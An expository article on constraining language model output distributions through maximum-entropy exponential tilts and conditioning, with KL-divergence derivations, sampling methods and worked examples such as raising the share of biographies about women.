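# Steering language model output distributions to satisfy constraints: maximum-entropy and conditioning approaches

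## Language models as probability distributions, and constraints on them

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. To generate text, the model repeatedly draws from these probabilities. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since the outputs are random, a full description of a model's behaviour is a probability distribution, which gives the probability of every text the model could produce.

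People who build or deploy a language model often want its output distribution to meet a requirement, for instance that no output is toxic, or that half of the biographies are of women. They usually want to leave the rest of the distribution unchanged, because changing it can easily damage the model's fluency, knowledge and variety. Two approaches make this goal mathematically exact. The maximum-entropy approach selects the distribution closest to the original among all those that meet the requirement. Conditioning removes the texts that fail a test and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

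### From next tokens to whole texts

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, plus a special symbol that ends the text. Call the original model the reference model, and write a(x) for the probability that it produces the text x, which consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the single steps:

a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · a(end | x₁ … xₙ)

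Suppose a model opens a text with "Anna" with probability 0.02, continues with "won" with probability 0.1, adds a full stop with probability 0.5 and then ends with probability 0.4. The text "Anna won." has probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

The probabilities at each step sum to 1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) states that this local normalisation implies the normalisation of the whole distribution, so that the probabilities of all texts also sum to 1, but this holds only if generation is certain to end. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a two-letter model that adds another "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches to "b", after which it never stops. Its finite texts have a total probability of only 1/3, and the other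 2/3 goes to infinite strings. They also prove that this cannot happen with a Transformer of fixed depth. Most current language models are Transformers, so for practical purposes a(x) is a proper distribution over finite texts.

The model defines a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, and everything below applies to each of these distributions individually.

Most requirements people care about concern finished texts. Whether a biography is about a woman or a proof is correct depends on all the tokens together, not on any single step of the product above. The model assigns a total probability to the texts with a given property, which is the sum of a(x) over those texts. "No toxic outputs" means that this sum is zero for toxic texts, and "half the biographies are of women" means that it is 0.5 for biographies of women. Both requirements constrain the distribution over whole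 texts, and changing any next-token probability changes the probability of every text whose product includes it.

### Pointwise and distributional constraints

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put such requirements into a common form. They start from features. A feature φ is a function that gives each text a number, often 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it does not, though a classifier's score between 0 and 1 serves as well. A constraint then fixes the average of the feature over the model's outputs. For a distribution p, that average is

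E_p[φ] = Σ p(x) φ(x),

where the sum runs over all texts x.

In the paper's running example, the feature φ₁ is 1 if a classifier judges the text to be about sports, and the feature φ₂ is 1 if the text mentions a female character. Requiring all outputs to be about sports and half of them to mention a female character means setting E_p[φ₁] = 1 and E_p[φ₂] = 0.5.

The two equations have the same form but impose different kinds of constraint. A feature that is never larger than 1 can only average 1 if it equals 1 for every text the model can produce, so the sports requirement is a pointwise constraint, which every output must meet. The requirement about women is a distributional constraint, which applies to the average of a feature over all outputs, so no single text can break it. For example, a model that meets both constraints can still produce a biography of a male footballer.

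A single toxic text proves that a model violates the constraint "no output is toxic", but no number of harmless texts proves that the model satisfies it. Checking a distributional constraint requires a sample, because a single text provides little evidence. Even with 100 biographies, we can estimate the share of women only to within about ten percentage points either way.

Training methods differ in the same way. Reinforcement learning, as developers commonly apply it to language models, scores each output separately and raises the average score. Khalifa and colleagues argue that such methods cannot enforce a condition on the collection of outputs. They tested a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it generated were about women. Each biography may be acceptable on its own, so scoring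 them separately gives no basis for penalising any of them.

The opposite confusion, stating a safety requirement as an average, is also risky. An average toxicity score of 0.01 can come from a model whose every output scores 0.01, or from one whose outputs score 1 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) raises the same problem for constraints on individual training examples, which can hold on average while single examples violate them by a large margin.

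When all the constraints are pointwise and the features take only the values 0 and 1, one function can replace them. Let the criterion b(x) be 1 if the finished text x meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Researchers call b a verifier in work on mathematics and programming, where it checks whether an answer is correct.

### Why meeting the constraint is not enough

If any text meets a pointwise constraint, a model that always outputs that text meets the constraint perfectly, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, and as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) do in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. For example, the output of a model that always writes "Anna won." is never toxic, and it is always about sports if the classifier counts that sentence as sports. Trivial models can also meet distributional constraints. A model that outputs "Anna won." half the time and "Peter won."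 the other half satisfies both parts of the sports example.

Something close to this happens in practice when training only maximises a reward. Khalifa and colleagues trained one of their comparison models to favour texts that were both "very positive" according to a classifier and probable under GPT-2. All 10,000 outputs sampled from it were the same sentence, which thanked supporters of journalism and passed the classifier.

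The new distribution has to meet the constraint while otherwise preserving the reference distribution. Preserving it helps maintain quality, since the reference model is often the only available standard for fluent text. It also matters where one good answer would seem to suffice. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that a model with a full distribution over answers can express how uncertain it is, which a model with one fixed answer cannot. However, this also preserves any flaws in the reference model that the constraint doesn't cover.

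### Measuring what changes: entropy and KL divergence

Keeping the rest needs a measure. Entropy is the simplest candidate. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

and it is large when the probability spreads over many texts and zero when one text has all of it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The model that alternates between Anna and Peter has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Entropy registers the collapse onto a few texts, but a model that emits random tokens has a very high entropy and is useless. What matters is spread over the texts that the reference model finds likely.

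The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes the reference into account. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is taken over texts from p, swapping p and q generally changes the value.

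Take a reference model a that produces biographies of women 10% of the time, and a distribution p that does so 50% of the time. If the texts within each group keep their relative probabilities, only the two shares enter the calculation:

KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats

KL(a‖p) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37 nats

Under a pointwise constraint, the gap between the two orders becomes infinite. If p now produces only biographies of women, KL(p‖a) is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, while KL(a‖p) is infinite because a assigns 90% of its probability to texts that have zero probability under p. KL(a‖p) is infinite for any pointwise constraint that the reference model sometimes violates, which is a good reason to measure the distance from the reference model as KL(p‖a).

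That measure also rules out the one-sentence model. For a model that always outputs the text x, the sum has a single term, and the divergence from the reference model is −log a(x). "Anna won." has probability 0.0004, so always outputting it gives a divergence of 7.8 nats, compared with 2.3 for the distribution that covers all the texts about women. The divergence is far larger for longer texts. It would be 241 nats for a biography of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.3.

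KL divergence can also compare a trained model π with the target distribution p that it should imitate. The forward KL, KL(p‖π), is large when π gives too little probability to texts that are common under p. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), is large when π produces texts that are rare or impossible under p, but it is much less sensitive to texts that π leaves out. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the names in this sense, but Khalifa and colleagues also apply "forward" to KL(p‖a), which involves no trained model.

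### Defining the target and sampling from it

There are two standard ways to choose the target distribution p. The first is to take the closest distribution to a, meaning the one with the smallest KL(p‖a) among all those that meet the constraints. If a gave each of N texts the same probability, KL(p‖a) would equal log N − H(p), so the closest distribution would be the one with the greatest entropy. This is where the name "maximum entropy" comes from. The second is conditioning, which sets p(x) to zero for texts that fail the criterion and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For a yes-or-no criterion, both give the same distribution, as Kim and colleagues and Kruszewski and colleagues state. For a distributional constraint, the closest distribution is typically an exponential tilt, which multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends on its features. Both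 approaches give a formula for p, but generating texts from p is a separate task.

For conditioning the formula is

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) b(x).

The products a(x) b(x) sum to less than 1 because the failing texts have dropped out, so we divide by the normalising constant Z to make them sum to 1. Here Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that a text drawn from the reference model meets the criterion. It is 0.1 for the criterion "is a biography of a woman" in the example above. Adding up the terms of Z one by one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Unless Z is tiny, though, it is easy to estimate by drawing texts from a and finding the fraction that pass.

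Once Z is known, we can compute the probability of any finished text under p, but this does not give us a way to generate texts. A language model such as a is both a distribution and a procedure for sampling from it, because it specifies the probability of each next token. The formula for the target p gives only a distribution, as Kim and colleagues stress, so the texts it scores must come from another source.

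The most direct remedy is rejection sampling, which Vesely, in *Rejection Method*, credits to the mathematician John von Neumann. Draw a text from a, return it if b(x) = 1, and otherwise throw it away and draw again. The probability of returning a particular text x on the first draw is a(x) b(x). The probability of failing once and then returning x is (1 − Z) · a(x) b(x), and so on for each further failure. The total is

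a(x) b(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(x) b(x) / Z,

which is exactly p(x). The method needs no training and no knowledge of Z, and every text it returns meets the criterion.

Rejection sampling can be slow because it needs 1/Z draws on average to produce one text that satisfies the constraint. That is ten draws for the women's biographies. Khalifa and colleagues found "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts, so a user who wanted a text with that word would need about 12,500 draws on average. The usual alternative is to train a model π that approximates p and generates at normal speed, but π may sometimes break the constraint or lose some of the target's variety.

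Korbak compares the two tasks to modelling and inference in statistics, where one first states one's beliefs and then works out how to compute with them. Separating the tasks helps developers diagnose bad outputs. If the formula for p favours the wrong outputs, perhaps because the toxicity classifier behind b misses some toxic text, a better sampler will only reproduce the error more accurately. If p is right but π is far from it, the training is at fault, and an estimate of the forward KL between them measures the remaining gap.

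## The closest distribution that meets the constraints

Suppose a developer has chosen features φ₁ … φₖ and, for each one, an average μᵢ that the model's outputs should have. Usually infinitely many distributions have those averages, so the target is the solution of a minimisation problem:

minimise KL(p‖a) subject to E_p[φᵢ] = μᵢ for i = 1 … k.

The closest distribution that meets the constraints is typically an exponential tilt of the model's original distribution, which weights each text x by exp(λ·φ(x)). Here λ holds one number per feature, and λ·φ(x) = λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x).

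### Origins in physics and speech recognition

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, asked how to assign probabilities when we know only a few averages, such as the mean energy of the particles in a gas. He proposed taking the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the known averages. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". With no information, the method gives every outcome the same probability, which *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes as the least prejudiced choice.

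In the framework of Khalifa and colleagues, this is the case where the reference distribution is uniform. That case is of little use for text because almost all token sequences are gibberish, so a uniform reference would need a huge number of constraints before its outputs looked like language. A trained language model already produces fluent text and needs constraints only where its behaviour should change.

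Speech recognition researchers applied the principle long before such models existed. Rosenfeld (1996) treated each sentence or document as a random variable. A recogniser combines its probability with the evidence from the sound signal. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* describes how observed frequencies of word pairs can serve as constraints on a distribution over whole strings. It also explains that researchers mostly turned to models that predict each word from the preceding ones because these are much easier to compute with and suit left-to-right processing.

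Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) returned to modeling whole sentences in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*. Their features could be any computable property of a sentence. They started from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, and compared how often grammatical features occurred in real text and in text it generated. Where the frequencies differ, a constraint can correct the model.

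The idea didn't catch on at the time. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* argues that training was complicated, that techniques that needed less computation captured most of the useful features, and that the gains were small. Even a feature worth a full bit per sentence adds only 0.05 bits per word in a 20-word sentence. Such small gains are a drawback for predicting text, but not for controlling what a model writes. If half of a model's outputs have some property and a developer wants all of them to have it, the required change is one bit per text.

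### Deriving the exponential tilt

Following Khalifa and colleagues, assume that texts have a maximum length, so that there are finitely many of them, and that a(x) is positive for each one. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term to the objective for each constraint. Each term has an unknown coefficient, which we later set so that the constraint holds. We need coefficients λ₁ … λₖ for the averages and ν for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

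L = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/a(x)) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Σ p(x) φᵢ(x) − μᵢ) − ν (Σ p(x) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to the probability p(x) of each text is zero:

log(p(x)/a(x)) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − ν = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)) · exp(ν − 1).

The last factor is the same for every text, so its only role is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/M(λ), we get

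p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / M(λ), with M(λ) = Σ a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)).

This is the exponential tilt. Because KL(p‖a) is convex in p and the constraints are linear, the point where the derivatives are zero is a minimum. The remaining step is to find the λ that gives the required averages.

### From 7.4% to 50%

The biography model of Khalifa and colleagues writes about women 7.4% of the time. Let φ be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and let the target be 50%. Then M(λ) = 0.926 + 0.074·exp(λ), and the tilted share of women is 0.074·exp(λ) / M(λ). This equals 0.5 when the two terms of M(λ) are equal, so

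exp(λ) = 0.926/0.074 = 12.5, and λ = ln(12.5) ≈ 2.53.

*Calibrating Generative Models* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) gives the general formula for λ when the feature is yes-or-no. If a share m of the reference model's outputs has the feature and the target share is μ, then λ = ln[μ(1 − m) / ((1 − μ)m)].

After division by M(λ) = 1.852, each biography of a woman is 6.76 times as probable as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as probable. The cost is

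KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · ln(6.76) + 0.5 · ln(0.54) = 0.96 − 0.31 = 0.65 nats.

If every biography had to be of a woman, the cost would be ln(1/0.074) = 2.60 nats. The same formulas give the costs of other targets:

| Target share of women | λ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 3.91 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 2.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.60 |

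Small corrections keep the distribution close to the reference model. Nearly tripling the share of women, to 20%, requires an eighth of the KL divergence that parity requires. This is because λ is the rate at which the minimum divergence grows as the target rises. At a target of 50%, one more percentage point adds about 2.53 × 0.01 = 0.025 nats, while close to the reference model's own share it adds almost nothing.

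If someone knows both distributions and reads outputs of the tilted model, each text gives them on average 0.65 nats of evidence that the outputs do not come from the reference model. That corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

The derivation assumed that every text keeps some probability, which cannot hold if a constraint forbids some texts altogether. Csiszár and Shields cover this case in *Information Theory and Statistics* (2004), and Khalifa and colleagues restate their result for language models. Provided that at least one distribution meets the constraints, there is exactly one closest distribution, and it has the form

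p(x) ∝ a(x) · 1[x ∈ S] · exp(λ·φ(x)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The support set S contains every text that has positive probability under at least one distribution that meets the constraints. The factor 1[x ∈ S] is 1 for texts in S and 0 for all others.

Because the target is unique, the reference model, the features and the required averages determine it completely. If two teams start with the same three, any difference between their trained models comes from the training. But the coefficients λ need not be unique. Smith and colleagues give the example of two identical features, where only the sum of their coefficients matters.

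The support set S enforces the pointwise constraints. If all texts must be about sports and half must mention a woman, S contains only texts about sports, and the tilt adjusts the share of them that mention a woman. With pointwise constraints alone, no tilt is needed, and the result is the original model conditioned on S.

Distributional constraints can also rule out texts. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% of biographies to be about science, 40% about art, 10% about business and 10% about sports. These targets add up to 100%, so if no biography counted under two professions, there would be no room for biographies outside all four, which make up about 58% of the reference model's output. Biographies that count under two professions leave some room for the others, but how much depends on the overlaps. If targets add up to more than 100% and the categories don't overlap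 enough, no distribution can meet them.

S is often hard to work out, so Khalifa and colleagues rely on another part of the theorem, which shows that ordinary tilts with finite λ come arbitrarily close to p. A large finite λ can therefore replace an infinite one. In the biography example, λ = 10 yields 99.94% women.

The last part of the theorem is the Pythagorean identity. For every distribution c that meets the constraints,

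KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

The name comes from the analogy with a right-angled triangle, where KL divergence corresponds to squared length. For an ordinary tilt the proof is short. The difference KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p) is the average under c of log(p(x)/a(x)). Since log(p(x)/a(x)) = λ·φ(x) − log M(λ), this average depends on c only through the feature averages, which are the same for every distribution that meets the constraints, including p. The difference therefore equals its value at c = p, which is KL(p‖a).

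The identity splits any solution's divergence from the reference into an unavoidable part, KL(p‖a), and an avoidable part, KL(c‖p). Suppose half of the reference model's biographies of women are about athletes, and a model reaches 50% women by writing about female athletes only. Its divergence from the reference is 0.99 nats, of which 0.65 are needed to reach parity and 0.35 come from excluding all other women (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

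If a model misses the constraint, the right-hand side needs a correction term, λ·(E_c[φ] − μ). At 40% women instead of 50%, this term is 2.53 × (−0.1) = −0.25 nats, so such a model can be closer to the reference than the target distribution is. A low divergence from the reference model is therefore evidence of success only if we also check the constraint.

The identity also allows developers to add constraints in stages. Among distributions that meet the old constraints, KL(c‖a) and KL(c‖p) differ by a fixed amount, so the same distribution minimises both. Imposing the old and new constraints together therefore gives the same result whether developers start from p or from a. Khalifa and colleagues write that the old values of λ can be reused directly, but in general they are only a starting point. If most of the scientists in the reference model's output are men, raising the share of scientists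 lowers the share of women, and the coefficient for women has to rise to restore that share.

### Finding λ from samples

With a single yes-or-no feature, we only need the reference model's share m, which we can estimate by counting. In general, there is no such formula when several features overlap or a feature has many possible values, and we can't compute M(λ) because it is a sum over too many texts.

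Khalifa and colleagues solve this with self-normalised importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. Draw N texts x₁ … x_N from the reference model, give each the weight w_j = exp(λ·φ(x_j)), and take the weighted average

μ̂(λ) = Σ w_j φ(x_j) / Σ w_j.

The weights correct for sampling the texts from a instead of p. Dividing by their sum cancels the unknown M(λ), which would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. As N grows, μ̂(λ) approaches the true average under the tilt. The texts do not depend on λ, so one batch is enough to try any number of values. Gradient descent then searches for the λ that minimises the squared distance between μ̂(λ) and the required averages.

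Khalifa and colleagues stop the search once the squared distance falls below 0.01. This tolerance is loose when there is only one feature, because it permits an error of up to 0.1 in the average. A search for 50% women could stop at a λ that yields 40%.

Smith and colleagues find λ by maximising a different function,

λ·μ − log M(λ).

This is the dual problem in optimisation theory. The slope of the dual function in the direction of each λᵢ is μᵢ minus the average of φᵢ under the tilt, so the slope is zero in every direction exactly where the tilt meets the constraints. The function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and its value there equals the divergence KL(p‖a). Smith and colleagues replace M(λ) with the average of exp(λ·φ(x_j)) over N samples. The slope of this sample version is μ − μ̂(λ), so an exact solution also satisfies the equation that Khalifa and colleagues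 try to solve. Standard software for convex problems can find this solution.

The dual also connects this method to the earlier work on speech, where the required averages came from a collection of real text. Csiszár and Shields prove that in this case the closest distribution is also the tilt that makes the collection most probable, as long as the constraints don't force any text's probability to zero. Minimising the change to the reference model then gives the same λ as fitting the collection by maximum likelihood.

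For the biographies, a moderate sample is enough to estimate λ. Among 1,000 texts, we expect 74 about women, with a standard error of about 8. Counts one standard error below and above this, 66 and 82, give λ = 2.65 and λ = 2.42. Tilting with these values makes 53% and 47% of the biographies about women.

### When the sample is too small

The sample problem has a solution only if some weighting of the drawn texts produces all the required averages at once. This means the vector of required averages must lie inside the convex hull of the samples' feature vectors. If it lies outside, λ grows without limit during the search, even though the true problem may have a solution.

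Smith and colleagues encountered this in a simulation. Their generative model produced vectors of k independent numbers, each positive with probability 0.5, and they constrained each probability to be 0.8. The correct λ is ln 4, or 1.39, for every constraint. With 100,000 samples, training based on the estimated λ worked well for fewer than ten constraints. With more than 30, the sample problem usually had no solution.

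Each of these features is common, but the combinations required to meet the target are rare. To reach an average of 0.8 in all 30 positions, the weighting has to put heavy weight on samples with at least 24 positive numbers. Under the original model, such samples occur about 7 times in 10,000, so a batch of 100,000 contains around 70 of them. The weights on these few samples have to bring all 30 averages to the target at once, and the share of such samples shrinks quickly as k grows.

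The same difficulty arose in protein design, where researchers wanted a model's structures to match natural proteins on 99 statistics. With 2,500 samples, they had to cut the constraints to 15 before the problem became solvable.

A single rare feature can cause the same failure. GPT-2 produces the word "Wikileaks" in 8 of every 100,000 texts, so a batch of 10,000 has a 45% chance of not containing it. If no sample contains the word, no weighting of the samples can raise its frequency above zero. A batch of 100,000 will usually contain a few examples, but with only 8 expected, the standard error of λ is about 0.35. A tilt meant to produce the word in 50% of texts would then typically produce it in 41% to 59%.

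Those 8 texts would also carry half of the total weight. If 6 of them happened to be about politics, we would estimate that three quarters of all texts with the word are about politics, and a further constraint on political content would depend on this chance result. Smith and colleagues note that a target far from the original model requires many samples, perhaps too many to be practical. One solution is to draw the samples from an intermediate model that already produces the rare feature more often, provided that the weights account for the change of model.

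### Why KL, and why in this order

Jaynes's argument for maximum entropy does not determine which divergence to use here, because it concerns what to believe given incomplete information. A developer who demands 50% women is setting a requirement rather than reporting a fact about the world, so there is no missing information to be noncommittal about. The aim of adding nothing beyond the stated requirement still applies, but other measures of change could serve it too. Smith and colleagues justify KL divergence only by its simplicity and tractability.

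For many constraints, the choice of divergence makes little difference. KL(p‖a) and KL(a‖p) are both f-divergences, which have the form Σ a(x) f(p(x)/a(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Csiszár and Shields show that merging texts into groups never increases an f-divergence, and that if f is strictly convex, the divergence stays the same only when p(x)/a(x) is constant within each group. If we group texts with equal features, then for any strictly convex f the closest distribution keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, because changing them would increase the divergence without helping to meet any constraint. The choice of f affects only how probability is split between groups, and for a single yes-or-no feature the constraint already fixes that split. Every f-divergence with strictly convex f therefore gives the same 50% solution for the biographies.

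Different divergences can give different results when a feature takes more than two values. Suppose a model's texts have politeness scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, each a third of the time, and the target average is 0.7. Minimising KL(p‖a) gives the three scores probabilities of 15.4%, 29.2% and 55.4%. Minimising KL(a‖p) replaces the exponential factor with a reciprocal one, p(x) = a(x)/(ν − λφ(x)), and gives 16.9%, 26.1% and 56.9%. *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy* (2014) shows that relative α-entropy, a generalisation of KL divergence outside the f-divergence family, leads to a power law instead of an exponential.

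KL(p‖a) still has the advantage that it can stay finite under pointwise constraints. According to Csiszár and Shields, it is also the only f-divergence for which adding constraints in stages always gives the same result as imposing them all at once. With any other f-divergence, the target could depend on the order in which a developer added the constraints.

A more consequential assumption is that texts with equal features keep their relative probabilities. The tilted model therefore generates texts about women more often than the reference model does, but the distribution of content within those texts stays the same.

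Raising the share of a group therefore raises the share of everything typical of that group. Suppose 40% of the reference model's biographies of women are about actresses, and these make up 3% of all its biographies. After the tilt to 50% women, they make up 20%. The model now writes about women as often as men, but its biographies of women cover the same narrow mix of occupations. To change that, the developer has to add occupation as a feature and specify its target average.

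## Conditioning on a criterion compared with maximum entropy

For a pointwise constraint, conditioning and maximum entropy give the same target distribution. They can differ when a developer cares about how high texts score or what share of outputs has some property.

### The same target for a pointwise constraint

For a criterion b with acceptance rate Z, the conditioned distribution is p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, so texts that pass keep their relative probabilities.

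Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other saying Africa. If the reference model finds the first sentence 100 times as likely as the second, and both meet the criterion, the first is still 100 times as likely after conditioning. They conclude that conditioning does not distort the model's knowledge over the outputs that pass. But conditioning protects that knowledge only where true and false statements both pass. If the criterion requires the word "Africa", the true sentence fails, and the false one becomes 1/Z times as probable as before.

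To show that p is also the closest distribution, take any distribution q that produces only passing texts. For those texts a(x) = Z·p(x), so

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / (Z·p(x))) = KL(q‖p) − ln Z.

The term −ln Z is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p) is zero only if q = p. Therefore, only the conditioned distribution attains the smallest divergence from the reference model, which is −ln Z nats.

Rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws on average, which equals exp(KL(p‖a)). The number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out for the choice of a single next token in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. If half of all texts pass the criterion, the divergence is 0.69 nats and sampling takes two draws on average. If 1% pass, these rise to 4.61 nats and 100 draws. The 12,500 draws needed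 to get a text with the word "Wikileaks" from GPT-2 correspond to 9.43 nats. Excluding rare failures requires a much smaller divergence, only 0.001 nats if 99.9% of a model's outputs are already harmless.

Each criterion a developer adds increases the KL divergence from the original model and multiplies the average number of draws needed to get a text that qualifies. If 10% of the model's texts are about sports and 10% of those mention a woman, each criterion adds 2.30 nats and multiplies the draws by ten, so conditioning on both gives a divergence of 4.61 nats and takes 100 draws on average.

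### Scores: a threshold or a tilt

Many criteria are based on a score, such as a classifier's rating of how polite a text is. A developer can turn the score into a criterion by setting a threshold, or use it as a feature and require a higher average.

Suppose the score s has a standard normal distribution under the reference model. Keeping the top 1% of texts means conditioning on s > 2.33. The mean score of the kept texts is the normal density at the threshold divided by the probability of exceeding it, or 0.0267/0.01 = 2.67. The KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the reference model is ln 100 = 4.61 nats.

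A tilt can reach the same mean. Multiplying the normal density by exp(λs) gives

exp(−s²/2) · exp(λs) = exp(−(s − λ)²/2) · exp(λ²/2),

so the tilted score is again normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is λ. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) use the same example in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*. The logarithm of the probability ratio is λs − λ²/2, and its average under the tilt is λ²/2. With λ = 2.67, the cost is 3.55 nats.

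| | Top 1% of texts | Tilt to the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Cost in nats | 4.61 | 3.55 |
| Outputs scoring below 2.33 | none | 37% |
| Outputs scoring above 4 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Largest increase in a text's probability | 100-fold | no limit |

The conditioned distribution's KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.05 nats more than the minimum needed for its mean score. By the Pythagorean identity, this excess equals its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. Conditioning with a divergence of only 3.55 nats from the original keeps the top 2.9% of texts, whose mean score is 2.29.

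The comparison reverses if the aim is to keep outputs above the threshold. Conditioning puts every output above 2.33 with a KL divergence of 4.61 nats from the original distribution. A tilt always leaves some probability below the threshold, and getting 99% of outputs above it requires moving the mean to 4.65, which gives a divergence of 10.8 nats.

Conditioning is therefore the better choice when a single bad output does harm, as with a wrong dose in medical advice. The tilted model has a high average, but 37% of its outputs still fall below the threshold. If only the average matters, as it might for the politeness of a customer service assistant, the tilt reaches the desired average with the least change to everything else.

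The choice also depends on how far the developer trusts high scores. The tilt multiplies a text's probability by 14 at the threshold and by about 1,200 at a score of 4. If texts with higher scores really are better, this is an advantage over conditioning, which makes no distinction among the texts that pass. But if some of the highest scores are classifier errors, the tilt makes those texts much more common. Conditioning on the top 1% makes no text more than 100 times as probable as before. Quantilizers, hypothetical AI systems that choose at random from the top fraction of their options, rely on a cap of this kind. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way to train chat assistants, targets a distribution tilted by the reward, so it has no such cap unless the reward is bounded.

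Selecting the top 1% of texts depends only on how the score ranks them, so replacing a classifier's probability with its logarithm changes nothing. A tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the same replacement generally gives a different target distribution. This gives developers a reason to prefer a threshold when their classifier ranks texts well but its numbers have no clear meaning.

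Developers who need both a minimum and an average can condition on the minimum first and then tilt the texts that remain.

### Proportions and Jeffrey's rule

A criterion b(x) applies to a single text, so it cannot express a property of the whole distribution, such as "half of the outputs are about women". In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) describe the same obstacle for updating beliefs. Someone who learns that an event T is true can condition on T, but someone who learns that T has probability 2/3 cannot condition on that, because it is not an event in the original space of possibilities.

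The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. His examples involve observations by candlelight, which change how probable someone finds various possibilities without making any of them certain. Jeffrey's rule gives each group of possibilities its new total probability and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. If φ is 1 for biographies of women and 0 for others, and μ is the target share of women, the rule is

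p(x) = μ · a(x | φ = 1) if x is about a woman, and
p(x) = (1 − μ) · a(x | φ = 0) otherwise.

For the biography model of Khalifa and colleagues and a target of 50%, the rule multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 0.5/0.074 = 6.76 and the probability of every other output by 0.5/0.926 = 0.54. The exponential tilt multiplies them by the same factors.

The agreement is general. For any division of the texts into groups g that do not overlap, we can split the divergence into two parts:

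KL(q‖a) = Σ q(g) ln(q(g)/a(g)) + Σ q(g) · KL(q(·|g) ‖ a(·|g)).

The first sum compares the sizes of the groups, and the second compares the texts within each group. The constraint fixes all the q(g), so only the second sum can vary. It is zero when each group keeps its internal proportions, as under Jeffrey's rule. The rule therefore gives the closest distribution that satisfies the constraint, and with μ = 1 it becomes ordinary conditioning. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes Jeffrey's rule as a generalisation of conditioning, and minimising KL divergence as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule.

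Jeffrey's rule requires a target for every group in such a division. If a developer asks for 40% of biographies to be about scientists and 40% about artists, and some people are both, the two targets do not determine what share should be about people who are both. Jeffrey's rule then gives no unique answer, but minimising KL divergence still does.

The rule also shows how to sample from the target. One flips a fair coin to decide whether the next biography will be about a woman, then draws from the reference model until it produces a biography that matches. This takes an average of 13.5 draws when the biography must be about a woman and 1.1 when it must not, or 7.3 overall.

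### Conditioning a whole batch

"Half of the outputs" becomes an event if we condition on a batch of texts. Suppose we draw n biographies independently from the reference model, discard the whole batch unless exactly half are about women, and repeat until a batch passes. All positions in the batch are equivalent, so the first biography is about a woman with probability 0.5. The test depends only on the number of biographies about women, so the relative probabilities among biographies about women, and among the rest, stay as they were in the reference model. The first biography therefore has exactly the distribution that the tilt and Jeffrey's rule prescribe, for any even n.

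The biographies in an accepted batch are not independent. In a batch of two, exactly one must be about a woman. The dependence weakens as the batch grows. The probability that two given biographies are both about women is 22.2% in a batch of ten and 24.7% in a batch of 100, compared with 25% for independent draws.

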